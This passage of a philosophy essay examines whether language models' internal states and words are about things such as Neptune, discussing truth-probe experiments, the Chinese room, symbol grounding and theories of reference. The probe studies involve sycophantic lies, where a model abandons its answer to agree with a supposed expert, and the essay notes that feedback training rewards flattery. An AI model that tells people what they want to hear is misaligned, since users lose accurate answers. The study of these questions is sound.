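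Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used statements whose truth was a matter of definition, fact, logic, fiction or ethics, and found that probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But the probes failed on sycophantic lies, scoring only about 0.55. In these lies, a model answered a question, then changed its answer after a supposed expert stated a different belief. A probe trained on every kind of example at once did well on each kind, so some direction carries information about all of them.

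But the model doesn't seem to use that direction. Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along various truth directions on 1,024 factual questions. Pushing along most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over an incorrect one, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced it. So the general direction passes the information test but, in this experiment, fails the use test. The probe may have combined several narrower directions that the model does use. However, the questions were all factual, which may have put a direction that also reflects sycophancy at a disadvantage.

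Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model has an inner judgement and uses it, in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, and trained a linear probe on the activations just before the reply. The probe scored 0.815, but its score fell to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. The drop could mean that the model's judgement had changed, or that the probe was partly detecting how the model was about to reply.

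To separate these, they compared the activations for the same question and answer under different instructions. Since the thing to be judged stayed the same, any consistent difference had to come from the instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight. If w is the probe's direction and the columns of E are these few directions, the corrected probe is

(I − EEᵀ)w

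which is what remains of w after removing everything that lies along them. On the question about incorrectness, which they had not used to find E, the corrected probe scored 0.802. On whether a reply was safe, the improvement under negation was from 0.480 to 0.891.

Jang and colleagues also applied the use test. Adding the original probe's direction to the activations made the models more likely to say that an answer was correct. This happened when A meant "correct" and B meant "incorrect", and more weakly when the meanings were swapped, so the direction does not simply favour one letter. But the edit used the original probe, not the corrected one, so we can't be sure that the isolated judgement has this effect by itself.

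The judgements can also be mistaken in the sense that matters for the error test. With scores of about 0.8, the probe often ranks a wrong answer above a right one, and the model has presumably misjudged the answer in at least some of these cases. But a state that marks answers as plausible or familiar would make many of the same mistakes as one that marks them as correct. Telling these apart would require many answers that are familiar but wrong. The experiments also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the best current systems.

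A marker of truth can only reflect how the model has classified a statement, and the classification may be wrong. Finding such a marker therefore does not show that the model's states differ according to whether the statement is actually true, so it does not support the split view.

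## Can a computer's internal states be about things outside it?

Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that carries information about Neptune, and show that the model uses it to answer questions. This doesn't establish that the model thinks about Neptune. Nor does the fact that the model has only ever received text establish that its states are about words and not planets. The veridical-belief objection helps to explain why neither conclusion follows.

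The first inference goes from "this machine contains a representation of Neptune" to "this machine thinks about Neptune". A drawer with Le Verrier's letter in it also contains a representation of Neptune, but it doesn't think about Neptune. So containing a representation of a planet isn't enough for thinking about it, even if people use representations to think about planets. A thinker must at least use the representation in the right way, and use may not be enough either. The frog uses its inner state to aim its tongue, but one might hesitate to say that it thinks there is a fly in front of it.

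We can set out the second inference like this:

1. A computer's processes respond only to symbols.
2. A system's states can be about only what its processes respond to.

Therefore, a computer's states are only about symbols.

The cells in Le Verrier's brain responded only to chemical and electrical signals. If the second premise were right, his beliefs would have been about those signals, and his belief that Neptune lies beyond Uranus would have been false. That belief was true, so we should reject the premise. Cappelen and Dever draw a similar comparison in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a defence of the view that chatbots have minds. They say that text comes between a language model and the world just as our sense organs come between us and the world.

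It is also strange for a sceptic to want this conclusion. A state about a symbol is about something, so it has intentionality just as much as a state about a planet does. A sceptic would do better to say that the machine's states aren't about anything.

To argue for that, the sceptic has to name a condition that our nerve signals meet and the machine's symbols don't. It might be sensory contact with things, a history of natural selection, the ability to form intentions, or consciousness. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) proposes a social condition. On this view, speakers mean something only if they take on commitments that others can challenge, and language models have no standing in that practice, however capable they become. This kind of argument doesn't commit the fallacy, but its strength depends on the case for the added condition.

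### Outputs, states and beliefs

It helps to separate three questions about a computer:

1. Do the sentences it outputs mean anything?
2. Do its internal states have content?
3. Does it have beliefs?

Whether a system's internal states have content is a separate question from whether its sentences have meaning. An almanac contains meaningful sentences about Neptune but has no internal states that do anything. A frog plausibly has an internal state with content, though it produces no sentences. Someone who reads aloud from a language she doesn't know may utter a true sentence without believing it.

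Philosophers who seem to agree are often answering different questions. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, discuss the words a model outputs and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models' internal states have content, but don't claim that these models understand anything or have mental properties. Cappelen and Dever hold that models' words refer, that their internal states have content, and that the models understand and have mental properties.

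### The man in the room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument against machine understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out other characters as the book directs, and passes those back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer does when it runs one.

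A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that he would then contain a second system whose understanding he doesn't share. Searle's example doesn't rule this out, though it sounds odd.

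Searle's Chinese room argument is even weaker if we use it to show that the symbols in a computer aren't about anything. No single cell in Le Verrier's brain understood what Neptune was, yet states of his brain were about Neptune. Fodor's mechanisms can use an inner sentence without understanding it, and the man in the room has the same role as such a mechanism, so we can't infer much from his ignorance about the content of the states he helps to produce. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle was concerned with understanding, which he didn't explain.

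Cappelen and Dever dismiss Searle's Chinese room example more briskly. They think our reactions to a strange imaginary case count for almost nothing against billions of real conversations, and they list many things that ChatGPT can do and the man in the room can't. The list doesn't help much, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as anyone's. He would presumably say that no performance is enough.

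### Derived from whom?

Searle also held that any aboutness in our machines comes from us. He said we speak of tools metaphorically as having intentionality because "our tools are extensions of our purposes" (quoted in Stone and Stojnić 2026, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*).

The designers' intentions could plausibly explain the meaning of a fuel gauge's readings, or of the output of a program that turns weather data into a written forecast. The program's engineers decide in advance which sentences should go with which data. But nobody decided that a particular output of a chatbot should refer to Neptune. Training adjusted a vast set of numbers automatically, and the engineers find it hard to say what those numbers do. Stone and Stojnić conclude that we can't simply trace the meaning of the chatbot's output to its designers' intentions.

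A sceptic can reply that the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text, or from those who read the output. Ink marks do seem to mean something only because people use and interpret them in a certain way. But a belief can come from other people without depending on their interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Most of us know about it only from others, yet our thoughts are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them that way.

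Even if a model owes its internal states to human writers, those states could still be about things without anyone interpreting them. If learning from human writers were enough to make intentionality derived, most of what we learned at school would have only derived intentionality. The sceptic needs to show that the model's states are about things only because people interpret them, as ink marks are.

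### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of shapes leads only to more strings of shapes. Harnad was thinking of programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He proposed connecting the symbols to sensory representations, such as a representation of the shape that a horse projects onto the eye.

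Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that much the same problem arises for language models, even though these compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. They also argue that Harnad's solution doesn't work, because it only connects one inner state to another. Connecting the word "Neptune" to a sensory representation of a small blue disc doesn't explain what makes the word about Neptune unless we also know what makes the sensory representation about Neptune.

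They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. Engineers train a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network would have all the links between words and sensory data that Harnad could want, but only from recordings of other people's contact with the world. If recordings could connect a network to things, it is hard to see why text could not, though text carries less information.

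Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the things the messages are about, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. The octopus fails when it has to help with something new, such as building a coconut catapult.

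Coelho Mollo and Millière change the story so that the castaways may never notice the substitution. This improves the argument, which no longer depends on what the octopus can do. The question is then whether even perfect replies would be about coconuts.

Most people will probably feel that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, and they may be right. But as Mandelkern and Linzen observe, Bender and Koller's main argument is about what a system can *learn* from the forms of words, which is a different question from whether its words *refer*. In an example of Putnam's, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. Her statement is false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches even though she couldn't pick one out.

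### Can a model talk about Neptune?

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's history can connect it to a thing even if the speaker knows almost nothing about that thing. In one example, Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which claims that he proved arithmetic incomplete, though Kurt Gödel actually did. When Luke sends the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the same sentence, they would not have said anything about Peano.

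Luke differs from the ants because he got the word from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model's training text has a history too, since people wrote "Neptune" in it to talk about Neptune. So a model's word "Neptune" might refer to the planet, if the model belongs to our linguistic community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it does.

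They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. He learns to communicate this way, and one day writes something about Peano. It is natural to say he has referred to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that having only text cuts a system off from the world. But Izzy is human, and a sceptic can say that he refers to Peano because he is conscious and can form intentions.

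Saul Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as whoever he got it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, he isn't talking about the emperor. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam had a similar requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be undemanding, since small children use names without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model could have it.

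Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it could not. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had the right intentions.
2. Language models don't have these intentions.

Therefore, their outputs are meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has said something false, although her hearers naturally interpret it as true. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. To have that intention, she only needs to have used the word because of her concept of the animal, not of the sporting equipment, and she need not have consciously planned it.

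Their second premise relies on how language models work. Software breaks text into fragments called tokens and gives each one a number. They say that "bat" therefore gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same kind of network could also process protein sequences or recordings of a fish's brain, so they doubt that anything in it marks its data as language. They add that any beliefs a model might have would be about statistical relations among tokens.

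The point about "bat" holds only for the first stage of processing. As Stone and Stojnić explain, a mechanism called attention then changes a word's vector according to the words around it. "Vulcan" can name a Roman god or a hypothetical planet inside Mercury's orbit, and a model's vectors for the word can differ between a text about mythology and one about astronomy. Different vectors may not amount to different concepts, but the word's ambiguity doesn't by itself show that the model fails to distinguish the two meanings.

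The comparison with a fish's brain proves too much, because the same reasoning would count against brains. An impulse in the optic nerve is much like one in the nerve from the ear, and nothing in the impulse itself marks it as being about light. Claiming that a model's beliefs would be about tokens because it learned to predict tokens seems like claiming that Le Verrier's beliefs were only about his nerve signals.

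Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has English grammar but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its texts were the same as in English texts, a network trained on them would have exactly the same numbers inside it. They use this against the suggestion that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The case seems to show that nothing inside the network determines what its words mean. But the same was true of Le Verrier and his duplicate, and it didn't follow that their thoughts had no content.

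### Are intentions necessary?

Stone and Stojnić describe the debate as a conflict between three claims: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, outputs are meaningful only if they come from communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the outputs are meaningful, while Cappelen and Dever hold that chatbots do have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that outputs need such intentions to be meaningful.

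Stone and Stojnić point out that people often produce words they didn't intend. Someone who says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket" has used the word "bat" by mistake. In another example, a doctor means to send her child the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, he can fairly say that he was following instructions. On their account, the history of the item that the speaker's language-producing mechanism selected determines which word the speaker has used. They think a language model can contain the right kind of mechanism.

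Their examples show that what someone says can differ from what she intended to say. They don't quite show that intentions are unnecessary, since the doctor and the tennis player both intended to say *something* in English, while the ants didn't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could require only that general intention, though their example of Sita was supposed to show that we need more specific ones.

Other philosophers try to replace Kripke's intention with something simpler. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes several recent proposals. Steffen Koch suggests that a model's design can replace the intention, since engineers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp thinks that even mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. Both suggestions seem plausible for a name like "Neptune", which already has an established use.

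A name's reference is harder to explain when the model made up the name. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up a name for one part of the picture. The model can't have inherited that name's reference from its training text. In Pepp's view, a model might refer to the part through a primitive capacity to have a particular thing in mind. If so, we can't explain everything a model's words refer to without deciding whether its internal states are about anything.

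Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why we learn from them. They say we treat the outputs as if a competent speaker had produced them, which gives them an "ersatz" meaning. This explains how an output can be useful, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of why we complain that an output is false when a chatbot invents a quotation. Stone and Stojnić take such complaints at face value, and say that we can criticise an output as false only if it means something.

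### Training and the approval of raters

Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most detailed argument that a model's internal states could have content. They combine two familiar conditions: the states must have suitable causal connections to things in the world, and they must have a function that comes from selection or learning. The causal connections run through people. For example, astronomers observed Neptune and wrote about it, and training on their writing shaped the model's internal states.

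The second condition is harder to meet. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text, and a prediction is right if it matches the text, even if the text is false. A model trained only on the writings of 1860s astronomers who accepted Lescarbault's sighting of the planet Vulcan might predict "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's orbit". Vulcan does not exist, but the model may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, and nothing in that training makes the output a mistake.

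Coelho Mollo and Millière think a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can supply the missing standard. People rank several outputs for each prompt, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Engineers then adjust the model so that its outputs score well. Raters are typically told to prefer truthful answers, among other things. So the model acquires the function of producing outputs that match the world, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one.

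But the training directly rewards approval. Raters in the 1860s might have approved of the sentence about Vulcan, and the training would have strengthened it just as it would a true one. Stone and Stojnić make the related point that this kind of training reflects what raters prefer, and that they often prefer flattery. This makes the frog a discouraging comparison. Its state could be about food because food had kept its ancestors alive, but for the model, approval plays that role.

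Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the engineers were trying to make the model truthful, and that deliberate design can give something a function. That seems right, but the sceptic will say that a function we give a machine provides only derived intentionality.

They could also say that rewarding a model for pleasing people can still give it states about planets. A child who learns astronomy to please her teacher learns about planets, not just about her teacher's approval. This is a better reply, but the child could already think about things before the lessons began. We would still need to know whether the model's states got their function from tracking planets or from tracking what people say about planets. The argument makes it plausible that a model trained on text could have states about Neptune, but it doesn't show that feedback from raters is enough to produce them.

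### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever think that most of this debate wrongly starts from theories of reference. We are much more confident that people can talk about Paris than we are of any such theory, so we shouldn't give up that belief because a theory conflicts with it. They say the same about ChatGPT. In their view, when someone asks it for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it, so it must know what the words mean and therefore have beliefs. If a sceptic says that ChatGPT fails some condition for reference, Cappelen and Dever reply that it does refer, so it must meet the condition.

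This is a sensible way to argue about people, but when we use a chatbot, we observe a sentence that would answer our question if a person had written it. Sceptics dispute whether the chatbot *answers* us in the sense that implies belief. The observation is better evidence that the output is meaningful than that anything believes it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which people watched simple shapes moving on a screen and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots differ from cruder systems such as ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' remarks into questions. They say the impression that ELIZA is a linguistic agent soon disappears, but the same impression of current chatbots doesn't. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression can last without being correct.

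In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers urges researchers to look inside AI systems for propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. His central challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to build a system that records all of an AI's most relevant attitudes over time.

Finding the concepts that are active in a model isn't enough to identify its attitudes, such as its beliefs. The concepts *kill* and *humans* are active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either. A model might represent that the planet Vulcan exists because it believes this, because it is supposing it for the sake of argument, or because someone has asked it for a story. Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from stored ones. A belief about Neptune that a model wasn't using would presumably be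 in the fixed numbers it learned in training, while a judgement it was making would be in its current activations.

The programme develops an idea from the 1970s. The philosopher David Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how we could work out what he believed, wanted and meant. In Donald Davidson's version, we could use only Karl's behaviour. A computer suits Lewis's version better than Karl did, because researchers can record everything that happens inside it. But if duplicates can think about different planets, we would need to know where a model's training text came from as well as what happens inside the model.

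Chalmers wants to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, so he suggests looking for "generalized" attitudes, which need not be mental. A thermostat might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70, though few people would say that it believes or wants anything. This is a reasonable way to begin, and it lets researchers set aside whether a system has beliefs, but they still have to ask what makes its states about anything. If a log contains the entry "represents Neptune as existing", the entry is correct only if something makes the system's state about Neptune.

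### Neptune exists and Vulcan doesn't

Suppose a model outputs "Neptune exists" and "Vulcan does not exist", and researchers have found the internal states it uses to produce these sentences. If those states were about the model's symbols, the second output would express a false belief, because the symbol "Vulcan" exists. Every serious theory of content can avoid this result, but the theories disagree about what the states are about.

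Theories based on correlation face a small technical problem. Neptune existed throughout the model's training, so nothing in the model could have varied with whether Neptune existed. But the model might have a state that it enters for names of real things and not for other names. We can then ask what the model's states for "Neptune" and "Vulcan" contribute.

| Theory | What is the Neptune-state about? | What gives the Vulcan-state its content? |
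|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Neptune or text about it, since both are among its causes | Nothing that could make it about a planet |
| Fodor | Neptune, but only if the state doesn't depend on a fixed set of phrases | A law about what such a planet would cause |
| Teleosemantics | Planets, text or approval, depending on what training selected the state for | The functions of simpler states, such as those for planets and orbits |
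| Inferential role | Nothing settles whether it is Neptune or a duplicate | Its connections with Mercury, orbits and so on |
| Shea | Neptune, if informing people about planets is one of the model's task functions | The theory does not cover it |
| Consciousness-based theories | Nothing in its own right, unless the model is conscious | The same condition applies |

The theories disagree most about Neptune, because they disagree about whether a model's state can be about the planet rather than only the text. This is the distality problem, with text in place of the retina. Someone who thinks that the model's state is about text, but that Galle's observation wasn't about his own eye, can't justify the difference just by saying that the text is a nearer cause than the planet, because Galle's retina was too. They need to identify a further difference, such as what each system has the function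 of tracking.

A model could represent Vulcan, even though the planet doesn't exist, by combining simpler states for planets, orbits and Mercury, as Le Verrier combined his concepts, provided those states have content. But if they are only about text, combining them won't produce a thought about a planet.

If intentionality requires consciousness, as Kriegel's view implies, the details of training matter much less. An unconscious model would have no beliefs about Neptune, even if it had a camera and a telescope. Its outputs could still have derived meaning, as an almanac's do, and a log of its generalized attitudes might still help people predict what it will do.

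Anyone who takes this view then has to find out whether a given model is conscious, which is at least as hard as the question about content. Even if the model were conscious, that wouldn't settle what it was thinking about, just as Le Verrier's consciousness didn't settle which of two duplicate planets he was thinking about.
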